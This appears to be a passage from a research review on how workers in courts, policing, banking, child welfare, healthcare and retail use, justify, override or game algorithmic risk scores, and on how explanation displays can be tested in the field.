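Judges have to defend their decisions in public, so courts are a good place to study how people cite scores. Angèle Christin (2017) compared how journalists used web-traffic figures with how American criminal courts used risk scores. Administrators promoted the scores, but many judges and prosecutors gave them little attention. Some staff manipulated the scores, and others criticised them openly.

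Brayne and Christin (2021) combined fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. Supporters of prediction software in both places described it as more objective and efficient than human judgement. Police officers and court staff worried that it would devalue their skills and let managers watch them more closely, so they used it as little as possible or obscured the data it collected. Brayne and Christin conclude that prediction software moves discretion to less visible parts of an organisation, where it is harder to hold anyone responsible.

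Dasha Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a risk assessment tool for sentencing. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it. Pruss attributes this less to distrust of algorithms than to local customs about pre-sentence reports, changes that the state's sentencing commission had made to the tool after years of opposition, and poor communication with judges. A case file could therefore contain a risk assessment that had no effect on the sentence.

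Sino Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges about hearings that determine whether defendants go free before trial. They used scores selectively, for example to get through routine hearings quickly or to protect themselves from criticism over a controversial decision. A judge who releases someone can point to a low score if that person later commits a crime. This may partly explain why scores were more useful to these judges than to those in Pennsylvania, though the tools and courts also differed.

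Judges have reason to stress their independence in interviews, so their claims to ignore scores need checking. Their admissions that a score protects them from criticism are more credible because they are less flattering. But interviews can't establish whether a judge had decided before reading a particular score. An observer would have to record when the judge looked at the score, and compare the reasons the judge gave in hearings where the score supported the decision with those given where it didn't.

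### Police officers who supplied their own reasons

Intelligence officers in the Dutch police had to find reasons for predictions they didn't understand. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) is based on a 31-month ethnography. One of the researchers spent 565 hours observing the officers' work, mostly at a station in a large city, and conducted 33 interviews with intelligence officers, data scientists, police managers and patrol officers.

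The software, called the Crime Anticipation System, divided the country into small squares and predicted where and when crimes such as burglary were most likely. It coloured the riskiest squares on a map but gave no reasons. Police managers rarely looked at the map, so intelligence officers prepared a weekly summary for them.

At first the officers passed on every prediction, which meant choosing a time slot from a menu 168 times for each summary. Managers found the long lists easy to ignore. The data scientists urged the officers to add possible causes, such as drug users in the area or houses with poor locks. When the officers asked why the system had chosen a particular square, the data scientists gave them a list of all the variables in the model, but nothing to show which variables had mattered for that square.

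This is surprising, because the model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. If *p* is the predicted probability of a crime, the model has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₄₇*x*₄₇,

where each *x* is a variable, such as the number of recent burglaries, and each *b* is its weight. A programmer could have listed the largest terms for any square. Such a list would have explained the prediction without explaining why burglars preferred the street, but the officers would have had something better than a guess.

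They searched police records for causes instead. They added details such as "mainly student houses" without knowing whether these had affected the prediction. They also cut the summary from an average of 28 time slots and 56 locations to five time slots and two locations, dropping predictions that made no sense to them. Eventually they replaced the predictions with recommendations from their own analysis of crime reports. One officer said the team no longer referred to the system, while a manager still credited it with giving direction to police work.

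The officers first gave reasons to justify the software's predictions, but managers then used those reasons to decide what to do. One officer explained that police should patrol the area if a prediction was based on past crimes, but warn residents and encourage them to improve their locks if it was based on the area's wealth. A plausible but mistaken explanation could therefore lead to the wrong response even if the predicted location was right.

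The officers' own recommendations may have been better than the software's. They knew about recent local events, and had noticed the software predicting car burglaries in an area where they believed cars weren't allowed. Waardenburg and colleagues studied how the officers' role changed and did not test whose recommendations prevented more crime. The managers' misunderstanding is a problem either way, because a manager who thinks a model chose a location has no reason to ask whether an officer chose it instead. Researchers could look for such changes to the software's recommendations elsewhere by comparing each summary with that week's map and marking every item as copied, edited, dropped or new.

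### Bank staff with no decision to make

In 2019, Franz Strich, Anne-Sophie Mayer and Marina Fiedler studied loan consultants at a bank with a German software supplier, interviewing 39 consultants, 14 of the bank's managers and 11 people at the supplier. The software approved or refused loans of up to $100,000 by itself and set the terms, so it was not a decision support tool. The consultants had no say in these decisions but, according to the University of Passau, still had to present each one plausibly to the customer and justify it.

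The system generated guidelines for the conversation. In an illustration by Strich and colleagues, the software refuses a customer because of existing debts, and the consultant recommends applying again after repaying them. But consultants said they couldn't explain particular decisions. They had no access to the model, and its criteria changed as it learned from repayments. After 2015, the model began refusing people who had lived in Germany for less than six months, a rule that the supplier's managers had to approve. A consultant who didn't know about the rule could not have told a new arrival that waiting might help.

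Consultants who used to make loan decisions felt that the system had reduced them to data-entry assistants. Those who had moved from jobs such as the front desk were pleased that it let them work as consultants. Experienced consultants might be more tempted to add reasons from the old way of lending, and newcomers might be more likely to follow the guidelines. The interviews can't confirm this, and only recordings of consultations could show what each group told customers.

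Consultants did not necessarily explain their decisions more honestly under the old system. They sometimes approved loans partly because they knew the customer, and managers blamed the high default rate on inconsistent personal judgements. A consultant who refused a stranger could have cited income and debts without mentioning that a friend with similar finances had received a loan.

### Inputs adjusted to get a result

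Caseworkers who manipulated the CANS ratings of children's needs to raise foster parents' pay started with the output they wanted, whereas the Dutch officers and the bank consultants gave reasons for an output that already existed. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) describes the practice, based on observations of 55 meetings at an agency and 20 interviews. The payment appeared once a caseworker had entered the ratings, and if the foster parents thought it was too low, the caseworker entered higher ones.

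The agency repeated the assessment every six months and used the ratings to set foster parents' pay, so foster parents could lose money by helping a child recover. Caseworkers feared that a dispute over pay would cost the child a stable home, which gave them a reason to inflate the ratings. Half of the interviewees said new caseworkers learned to inflate ratings from colleagues and through experience. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* adds that the agency trained caseworkers to carry out the assessment but not to handle the conflicts that arose from using it to set pay.

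The designers of CANS intended it to record what people had concluded about a child's needs, so it is normal for staff to enter ratings after a discussion. A rating is suspicious, however, if it rises after the payment appears without any new information about the child. A database that keeps only the final version would not show this change.

An explanation display would also not show that a caseworker had raised a rating to get a payment. A feature attribution could accurately list "aggressive behaviour" as the main reason for the payment, and a therapist or judge who read it later might take the rating as an observation of the child. How often caseworkers raised ratings for this reason is unknown, because Saxena and colleagues relied on interviews and meetings and did not count altered assessments.

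Staff at the agency used another tool, called 7ei, to discuss how trauma had affected a child and what would help. Managers resisted combining its seven ratings into a single score because they thought staff were more likely to manipulate an assessment tied to one number.

### What clinicians have to explain to colleagues

Procter and colleagues argue that an explanation of a model leaves out much of what a clinician needs, because clinicians have to account for their decisions to colleagues and to the organisation. They base this on three of their own observational field studies of breast-cancer screening and treatment.

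One study examined British screening clinics where two radiologists read each mammogram. The first wrote a brief comment, such as "new", on a form. The second read this and might add that the change was probably related to hormone replacement therapy. A few words were enough because both knew what to look for. The form also stayed on file in case anyone questioned the decision later.

Another study followed the meetings where specialists planned treatment. A clinician summarised the patient's history, a radiologist presented the images, and a pathologist reported on tissue samples. The clinician then proposed the next step or worked it out with the others, and wrote down the decision. Anyone with relevant knowledge could add to or question what the others said, and surprising results often started a debate.

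The remaining study tested a prototype that marked suspicious areas on mammograms but gave no reasons. When radiologists disagreed with a mark, they had to explain why. One said a whole row of marks was on "innocent things". Another recognised a type of false mark that often appeared along the edge of the film. The radiologists were building what Procter and colleagues call a "biography" of the system, a memory of how it tended to behave. But they knew little about how it worked, so their explanations were likely to be incomplete and sometimes wrong.

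Procter and colleagues distinguish three ways of being accountable. A formal account, such as a completed form, has to make sense in many situations. A situated account is for a particular listener at a particular moment, and the speaker can try again if the listener doesn't understand. With natural accountability, no explanation is necessary because colleagues share enough training to see why someone is doing something.

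A heatmap is a poor substitute for an explanation of the particular case, because a colleague at a treatment meeting will want to know why this patient needs surgery. The clinician has to relate the marked area to earlier images and the biopsy, and explain the case differently to a nurse than to a pathologist. Nurses did similar work when they telephoned doctors about Sepsis Watch alerts.

The prototype made many false marks, but Procter and colleagues argue that clinicians would need explanations from even a more accurate tool, because its accuracy could vary between hospitals and types of tumour and change over time. They add that clinicians must keep showing that they are trustworthy, and would still have to explain their decisions even if the tool were as accurate as a radiologist.

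The point about varying accuracy is convincing. The other replies are weaker because colleagues could come to accept a well-tested AI result as they already accept a blood test. The prototype study can't resolve this question because it didn't test a version with explanations. Procter and colleagues attribute the prototype's failure partly to its lack of explanations, but its false marks may have been enough to cause it.

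One proposal is a shared, searchable record of the tool's outputs, what clinicians decided, and the eventual diagnoses. A radiologist could then tell a meeting, for example, that the tool had marked 40 similar spots and that three were cancer (these numbers are invented). This would help the team make a decision as well as defend it. The record would take work to maintain, and clinicians might write more cautiously if managers used it to audit them.

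### Cover for a decision, or a way to challenge it

A reason given after a decision can still be a good one. A radiologist may recognise a tumour at a glance but need a minute to say which feature gave it away. Once the reason is written down, a second radiologist can examine that feature and disagree. Similarly, an appeal court can examine whether a judge's reasons support the decision without knowing what first persuaded the judge. On this view, requiring people to justify decisions protects those affected, even if the justification does not accurately describe how the decision was made.

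The opposing view is that a score makes it harder to see who decided. UT Austin's *How Bias Sneaks into Big-Data Policing* quotes Brayne's warning about police data: "The appearance of objectivity is where the danger lies." The Dutch managers credited software with choices that intelligence officers had made. A judge who points to a score after an unpopular release also shifts responsibility, because the judge could have ignored the score.

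The effect of citing a score or explanation to someone else depends largely on what the listener can check and whether anyone can still change the decision. The second radiologist had the same images as the first and could dispute the finding. Bank customers could hear a reason and dispute it, but the consultant they spoke to could not change the result. A worker who cites only the supporting evidence also weakens any review, so reviewers should receive the whole output.

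It is harder to decide what to tell Allegheny's investigators. Withholding the score may protect families, since an investigator who knows that a family scored 19 might expect to find danger. The tool could instead give the supervisor a short list of factors to pass on, such as recent reports of a particular kind, and investigators could check these in the county's records. But if the supervisor disagreed with investigating and sent the report on only to avoid criticism for overriding the tool, the list would make the decision sound well founded.

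To test whether its explanations help people challenge decisions, an organisation can count how many decisions people challenge and how many of those it then changes. A low number of challenges is ambiguous, because people may be satisfied or may think objecting is pointless. An independent review of some unchallenged decisions would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Legal duties to give reasons

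European law gives some people a right to an explanation. In one Austrian case, a mobile-phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-assessment company. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula is not a sufficient explanation, but telling the customer how different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation) may be. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

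The ruling concerns automated decisions, so it fits the bank's lending system better than a tool that advises a human. But in 2023 the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Field evidence about whether staff decide before or after seeing a score could therefore matter in a legal dispute.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act deals more directly with decision support. If an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision significantly affects a person, that person can ask the organisation to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This is closer to what Procter and colleagues want than an account of the model alone would be. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing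 the main rules for high-risk systems, so an investigator would need to check which provisions applied on the day of the decision.

A legal right to an explanation does not guarantee an accurate one. An organisation might tell a parent in a letter that a score was "one of several factors", when the caseworker had decided before opening the tool. Or it might call the score advisory, when staff almost never dared to depart from it. A researcher with access to the letters, the logs and the staff can check whether the official explanation matches what happened.

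## Changing the explanation and testing it at work

Before improving an explanation, an organisation has to decide what people need it for. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in the United States who used AI in healthcare, finance and management. Doctors made the final decision and wanted explanations that helped them check the tool's advice. Bankers had to announce loan decisions made by software, so they needed reasons to give customers. Workers who were assigned shifts or tasks by software wanted a way to challenge its patterns. A single list of factors is unlikely to suit all three groups.

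### From an observation to a prediction

The goal of making a score "more transparent" is too vague to test. A designer should start from a problem a researcher has observed, and predict which decisions a new display would change and which would stay the same.

For example, a display could name the person whose records raised the score most, such as the jailed father in the Pittsburgh case. If the display works, screeners should ask about that person and override high scores more often when that person has no contact with the child, but not otherwise. If overrides rise equally in both situations, the display has only made staff more dismissive of high scores.

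| Observed problem | Possible change | Sign of success | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas County teams discussed the score and ignored the removal rates | Replace the score with the rate | Teams discuss how likely removal is | Teams call the rate "high" or "low" and carry on as before |
| Hotline staff thought each extra child raised the score | Put an up or down arrow beside each factor | Staff stop discounting scores for large families | Staff can read the arrows but treat large families as before |
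| Breast radiologists quickly dismissed marks on harmless spots | Put an earlier image beside each mark | They notice more spots that have changed | Reading takes longer and they dismiss the same marks |

### What Allegheny staff thought of new displays

In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) asked 12 screeners and supervisors at the Allegheny hotline about ten ideas for a new screen. Three were only prompts for discussion. Workers had mixed reactions to two displays of uncertainty, and some said they would ignore a range and use its peak. They rated the other five ideas as follows, though not everyone saw every idea.

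| Idea | Workers who expected it to help at least somewhat |
|---|---|
| Let workers add or remove information and see the new score | 8 of 8 |
| Suggest factors the worker may have missed | 6 of 7 |
| List what the tool did and did not consider | 6 of 8 |
| Show what happened in similar past cases | 6 of 9 |
| Give workers feedback on their own past decisions | 4 of 6 |

The similar-cases display listed the three past cases closest to the current one in the model's data. One screener thought such cases could support a recommendation. A supervisor objected, "It's not this case", and a screener feared that colleagues would expect similar cases to end the same way.

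Three cases are also too few to estimate a risk. If courts remove 10% of children with similar records, the chance that none of the three displayed children was removed is 0.9³, or 73%. The screen would therefore usually look reassuring but sometimes alarming for families at the same risk. The outcome rate among 100 similar cases would be more informative.

The most popular idea was to let workers leave out relatives who had died or had no part in the child's life. It needs the most caution because it changes the score as well as explaining it. The developers built the model on records that included such relatives, so nobody knows what removal rate goes with an adjusted score of 12. A worker could also try different combinations until the score matched a decision already made. Staff suggested showing the supervisor both scores and requiring a written reason for the change. The county should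 test leaving out relatives as a change to the tool.

Some experimental evidence supports listing what the tool did not consider. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises work by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), who found that people tended to give an algorithm's forecast the same weight whether or not they had useful information of their own. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used helped them judge when to depart from its forecast. However, that was a forecasting exercise. Nobody at the hotline has used any of the proposed displays on a live case, so the workers' ratings are predictions about their own behaviour.

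### Predictions in meeting slides

Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman (2019), in *Unremarkable AI*, designed a decision support tool to fit an existing routine. Earlier fieldwork had found that doctors choosing patients for an implanted heart pump rarely made the decision at a computer and thought most cases were straightforward, but did attend meetings where the whole team discussed patients. The tool would therefore fill in the meeting's slides from patients' records and put a small chart of predicted survival in one corner. Doctors could ignore the chart when it matched their view, and a nurse who hesitated to contradict a surgeon could point to it when it didn't.

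The team took a prototype to three hospitals. None would allow predictions about current patients on the slides, because the predictions might affect a life-or-death decision, so the researchers used invented patients that clinicians had assembled from parts of earlier cases. A doctor presented these patients at meetings in two of the hospitals, and the researchers interviewed 17 clinicians across all three.

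None of the interviewees objected to having predictions in the meeting, but a long, awkward silence followed each invented case. Clinicians said they couldn't judge a patient from data alone, and began to question the model instead. Some thought a chart showed that a pump would be futile, while others thought the same chart meant the team should operate before the patient got worse. One chart predicted 21 days of life if the patient had the operation "now", which confused doctors because they almost never operated on the day of the meeting.

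The study is good evidence that people would see a prediction placed there, but it can't show whether the chart would slow down the right decisions. Yang and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem in which clinicians wouldn't engage with a model that nobody had validated on real patients, but validating it in use would require a working display.

A hospital could partly test the explanation by running the model silently on current patients and presenting the slides months later, after the decisions had been made. The team would remember the patients and know what had happened to them, so the hospital couldn't test whether the chart would have changed the decision, but it could still find out whether doctors understood the chart.

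### The fashion-company experiment

Retailers can experiment on live decisions more easily because a mistake loses sales, not lives. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared two forecasting models at a large fashion company. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. Employees called allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store, and a store runs out if they send too few.

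For half of the decisions, allocators received a recommendation based on a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales:

forecast = *w*₁*S*₁ + *w*₂*S*₂ + *w*₃*S*₃,

where *S*₁ is last week's sales, *S*₂ and *S*₃ are sales in the two weeks before, and the weights add up to 1. With invented weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and sales of 10, 6 and 5, the forecast is 7.8. An allocator could follow this calculation. For the other half, the recommendation came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays, and allocators could not trace how it reached a number.

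When allocators felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the model they couldn't understand, and they performed better with it. Brown reports that overruling the simple model led to more stockouts, fewer sales and less revenue, even where the two models performed about equally well.

DeStefano and colleagues then conducted 31 interviews with ten decision-makers, two managers and two developers to find out why. They propose two mechanisms. The first is "overconfident troubleshooting", in which people reject a recommendation because they think they understand the process better than they do. Allocators made up stories connecting the simple model's inputs to its output, and used them to justify a change. In an invented example, an allocator sees the forecast of 7.8, remembers a storm two weeks ago, and sends 14 items. The storm may well have reduced sales, but not necessarily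 by that much.

The second mechanism is "social proofing". Allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model, which reassured them when they were unsure. The researchers attribute the result to the two mechanisms combined.

The experiment can't show how much the ability to follow a model mattered by itself, because the groups of decisions also differed in forecasting method and in colleagues' involvement. Two models can be equally accurate on average and still make different mistakes. An allocator who knew that the simple formula left out next week's holiday had a good reason to change its forecast. The researchers also looked for mechanisms only after seeing the surprising result, so the interviews suggest explanations that still need testing.

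The experiment also did not test an explanation display. The simple model was "interpretable" because its rule was easy to follow, and adding a feature attribution to the machine-learning model might have had a different effect. Georgetown University's *Harvard Business Review published a new article* points to a magazine version of the research, *People May Be More Trusting of AI When They Can't See How It Works*. The magazine title overstates the finding, because the experiment measured acceptance, not trust, and the title omits the colleagues' involvement.

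### Zara's price recommendations

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied changes to the display of Zara's pricing software that did not alter how it calculated its recommendations. During clearance sales, one manager per country reprices the remaining clothes, usually every week. The software forecasts demand and recommends the prices that should bring in the most revenue. It raised clearance revenue by 5.8% in a 2008 pilot, and managers' bonuses depended on revenue, so Zara expected them to follow its recommendations. But in the winter sales of 2010, managers followed only 61% of recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in franchise countries. They often cut prices that the software had recommended keeping.

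The managers were still trying to sell everything, as they had before the software arrived, and the screen still emphasized stock and speed of sales. Clearing the stock can mean selling too cheaply. If a shop can sell 100 coats at €20 or 80 at €30 (invented figures), it earns €400 more by leaving 20 coats unsold.

In summer 2011, Zara began displaying the measure the software was maximising, which was clearance revenue divided by the full-price value of the initial stock. This had no significant effect on adherence. A year later, the company added each manager's own figure for the same week and product group in the previous year. Adherence in franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 percentage points compared with the other countries. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca think the measure meant little to managers until they had something to compare it with.

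Zara made each change for everyone at once, so this was not a randomised experiment. The comparison managers also saw the new screen and had helped to improve it. The researchers considered whether the change only reminded franchise managers that the software existed, but rejected this because the 2011 change had produced no such effect. That is a reasonable argument against a reminder effect, but it does not rule out the influence of other things that may have happened in franchises in 2012.

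Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the franchise managers who had followed the tool least and fell by 4.7 points among those who had followed it most. The benchmark may have helped the first group more, but some of this pattern could be chance, since people with unusually low or high adherence in one season tend to be closer to average in the next. Revenue performance was also better in 2013 than in 2010, but without a comparison group it is hard to know how much the display contributed.

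Tapestry's allocators could see how the simple model calculated a number, and they disputed the calculation. Zara's managers saw the software's goal and how well they were doing by the same standard. Explaining the goal may lead to less second-guessing than explaining the formula. The two companies differed in too many ways for the comparison to establish this, but a retailer could test it by adding each display to the same model.

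### Keeping the model fixed

Let *A*(model, display) be the share of recommendations that people accept. Comparing a simple model that people can follow with a complex one that they can't gives

*A*(simple, shown) − *A*(complex, hidden) = [*A*(simple, shown) − *A*(simple, hidden)] + [*A*(simple, hidden) − *A*(complex, hidden)].

The first bracket is the effect of the explanation, and the second is the difference between the models. These invented acceptance rates show how misleading the total can be:

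| | Explanation hidden | Explanation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 60% | 55% |
| Complex model | 70% | 74% |

The explanation reduces acceptance of the simple model by 5 points and increases acceptance of the complex one by 4. Someone who compared only 55% with 70% might wrongly conclude that explanations reduce acceptance by 15 points.

With enough users, a researcher can vary both the model and the display. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18,947 French job seekers received recommendations from one of five algorithms, with or without additional information, making ten combinations. A second experiment included several versions of the display, two of which were explanations. Few workplaces have thousands of users, so most should keep one model and vary only the display.

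Experiments with language models need extra care because the advice and the reasons often come from the same text. Asking for reasons can change the advice, which may have happened in the radiology experiment where GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. A safer method is to generate and save the advice and reasons the same way for every case, then hide the reasons in a random half of the cases.

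Training, incentives and endorsements by colleagues should also be the same for everyone. In Krakowski and colleagues' (2025) field experiment at a drug company, salespeople did better when the company adapted training, incentives and procedures to their way of thinking. When it didn't, they could do worse than without AI. If only the users of a new display get extra training, any improvement may come from the training.

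### Whom to randomise

| What to assign at random | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Each worker uses both displays, so differences between workers matter less | Workers may apply what they learn from one display to the other cases |
| Workers | The test can pick up learning over time | Colleagues may look at each other's screens |
| Teams or sites | Less mixing between the groups | There may be too few teams to balance out their differences |

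Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, used two of these levels in one experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. They randomly chose which analysts got case lists from an algorithm instead of a manager, and separately chose which cases came with a suggested completion date. The algorithm's lists reduced on-time completion by 5 percentage points, while the dates raised it by about 4. It makes sense to vary the lists by analyst because a list affects an analyst's whole workload, while dates can easily vary by case. An explanation that teaches people how a model works is more like the list, so it makes sense to vary it by person.

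Assigning teams is expensive because decisions within a team tend to be alike. If each team makes *m* decisions and the correlation between them is *ρ*, then *n* decisions carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 20 teams making 100 decisions each and a correlation of 0.05, the 2,000 decisions are worth only about 336.

The groups should also have similar workloads. At Zara, each additional price category made managers in own-store countries 2.6 points more likely to depart from the software's price, but franchise managers 1.5 points less likely. A display given mainly to busy people could therefore appear to raise or lower adherence even if it had no effect.

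Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca could not tell whether a manager who accepted a price already had it in mind. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment that avoided this problem by asking workers for an initial choice before showing them the recommendation. Asking first may itself affect decisions, as with the care plans at the Nigerian clinics, so a workplace might do it in only a random tenth of cases. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, also recommends recording the algorithm's outputs and how advisers used them.

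### Liking, following and deciding better

People may like an explanation without following the tool more often, and they may follow it more often without making better decisions. A test should therefore measure all three.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | Ask users after several weeks of real work | People may like a display they seldom open |
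| Following the tool | Count changes from the initial choice towards the recommendation | Some of the advice they follow may be wrong |
| Deciding better | Have experts judge decisions without knowing which display the worker saw, or use a direct result such as stockouts | Experts may lack facts the worker had |

The hotline interviews measured only how much staff expected to like the displays. The main result at Zara was about adherence. At Tapestry, allocators followed the complex model more and also made better decisions, presumably because its recommendations were better than the changes they would have made.

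Compulsory use makes adherence even harder to interpret. For *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025), Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues interviewed 12 graphic designers at an online advertising company that required them to use an AI system, whether or not they trusted it. The system predicted how well each advertisement would perform, and designers revised their work in response to its score.

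People may need to notice a tool's mistakes to override it well. Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment on loan applications, varying whether evaluators learned the algorithm's reasons and how much information the decision required. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, evaluators and the algorithm together did better than either alone in all four combinations. The gain was largest when evaluators used contradictions in the algorithm's output to overrule its mistakes, which would have lowered their adherence to the algorithm.

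A display can also affect people who never see it. In another experiment covered by the same introduction, Zhang and Narayandas (2025) gave customer-service agents at a meal-delivery company AI-generated replies for chats. The agents answered faster and customers' mood generally improved. But customers who had just been talking to a chatbot became unhappy, because the quick replies made them suspect they were still talking to one.

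### A protocol for testing a display

The organisation should write down the limits in the right-hand column before it starts, including how large a delay or how many extra errors it will accept.

| Stage | What to do | Stop or redesign if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prediction | Name the problem, the users and the decisions that should change | Nobody can say what a user would do differently |
| 2. Technical check | Produce explanations for live cases without showing them | They change when the inputs don't, arrive too late or misstate the records |
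| 3. Comprehension | Ask about ten users, separately, what the display means for an old case | Users draw opposite conclusions from it |
| 4. Planted errors | Use old cases that include some wrong recommendations | Users accept more wrong advice than with the current screen |
| 5. Small live trial | Watch a few volunteers at work for two weeks | Hardly anyone reads it, or urgent work slows down |
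| 6. Randomised test | Keep the model fixed and compare the new display with the current one | Serious errors exceed the agreed limit |
| 7. Follow-up | Repeat the measurements after several months | The benefit has gone, or people have stopped checking the evidence |

Stage 4 is necessary because a live trial may contain too few wrong recommendations to reveal a problem. If a tool is wrong in 5% of cases, 200 decisions will include only about ten errors, and researchers could easily fail to notice that a display had doubled the number of errors people accepted.

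If hardly anyone reads the explanation in stage 5, the organisation should move or shorten it before paying for a large trial, because including so many non-readers would hide most of its effect. If people read it and still decide as before, the original prediction was probably wrong, and making the display more prominent is unlikely to help.

During stage 6, someone outside the project should check for harm on dates fixed in advance. The project team should not test the main result repeatedly and stop as soon as it seems favourable. If it tests the result five times at even intervals, each time at the usual 5% level, a useless display has about a 14% chance of appearing to work at least once. If a new version of the model is introduced, the test ends and the organisation should return to stage 2, because people would then be judging different advice.

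## Testing whether tools and overrides improve outcomes

Watching people use a tool can't show whether it helps, because nobody sees what would have happened to the same families without it. Comparing cases where staff consulted the tool with cases where they didn't can give contradictory results. In the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, the agency received another report within two years about 56% of the children whose teams had used the score, and about 51% of the others. In a second comparison in the same paper, with a larger sample, new reports were 3.2 percentage points less common when teams used the tool. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the score, because teams chose when to consult it.

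Random assignment avoids this problem, because staff don't choose which families' scores they can see. In a natural experiment, researchers look for a rule or accident that has a similar effect, such as a cut-off or a meeting schedule. They then have to argue that the rule or accident was otherwise unrelated to how the families fared.

The choice of outcome matters too. Suppose a tool predicts which children will be removed from their homes, and staff respond to high scores by looking harder for problems in those families. More of those children may then be removed, which would make the tool seem accurate even if no child were safer. Ideally, some of the evidence would come from outside the agency.

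### A trial that used hospital records

*Better Together?*, by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, describes a trial that used hospital records. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five people met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. They could see a score, much like the one in Douglas County, for a randomly chosen group of households but not for the rest. A household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again.

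Staff wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one, and may have looked at it in others. The main results are intention-to-treat effects, which include the cases where nobody looked at the score.

Children whose teams had access to scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, a drop of 0.034 per child from an average of 0.166. Five other kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment also became less common. The county still investigated about 30% of children in the trial, so it did not achieve this by investigating more families.

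The size of the benefit is uncertain. If the tool had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference in injuries at least this large about 7% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 43% fewer injuries to 2% more. An index combining all six kinds of visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), a slightly clearer result. But Grimon and Mills had registered the six components in advance without registering how they would combine them, and a simple count of the visits gives p = 0.10.

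The results have also changed between drafts. An abstract in the American Economic Association's *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* (2024) reported that injuries fell by 32% and that staff with the tool investigated more low-risk children and fewer high-risk ones. The odd pattern in investigations disappeared after Grimon and Mills excluded 544 children whose reports had gone to overflow meetings, where nobody used the tool. They also corrected a software error that had made the narrowing of gaps in harm between social groups look highly significant. The current estimates still suggest these gaps narrowed, but are too imprecise to rule out no change.

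Even a modest benefit could justify the cost. The tool cost about $280,000 over two years, and Grimon and Mills estimate that it kept about 20 children out of the worst 1% for hospital-recorded harm. At a public cost of at least $62,500 per maltreated child, that would save at least $1.25 million. This figure counts the full cost of maltreatment as avoided for each child, though many of them may already have suffered some.

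### How staff chose differently

Staff who could see the scores did not investigate more high-scoring children, but they seemed to choose better which children to investigate. Later hospital records showed less harm among the children they decided not to investigate than among those not investigated in the comparison group. Caseworkers found injuries in about 11% of the children who were investigated, compared with 6% in the comparison group. The caseworkers who visited the families did not normally know the score, so it probably did not lead them to look harder.

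The tool gave no reason for any child's score. Staff knew what kinds of records it used and that the new allegation was not among them. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved staff the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation and on how the family's circumstances had changed.

They tested this on the notes that teams wrote during meetings. When a score was available, the notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to include words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". Custody is a good example of information that staff could get from the report but that was unavailable to the model. The words about time are weaker evidence, because some refer to a family's past, which the model already used. All these words are only a rough guide to what a team was thinking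 about.

The difficult cases provide better evidence. When the notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear", access to the score reduced the harm index by about 0.1 standard deviations. It made no difference in the other cases. The results were similar for reports that took at least 15 minutes to discuss and for children with a recent hospital visit. This fits the idea that the score freed up attention, since easy cases need little of it.

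### Results from other counties

The Douglas County transcripts came from a larger trial, which Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025) report in *Algorithms and Decision-Making*. The trial began in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Because the county randomised teams instead of families, a family could have a score the first time someone reported it but not the second, which makes long-term effects hard to measure. Wildeman's team reports that investigations of high-risk cases rose slightly, while those of low-risk cases did not fall. According to *Better Together?*, teams with scores took slightly less time and made somewhat different decisions, but the trial was too small to detect effects on children's later lives, partly because of the pandemic. The trial is therefore not evidence that access to a score fails to protect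 children.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors used a predictive risk score to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and to fewer new reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that access to the score widened racial disparities.

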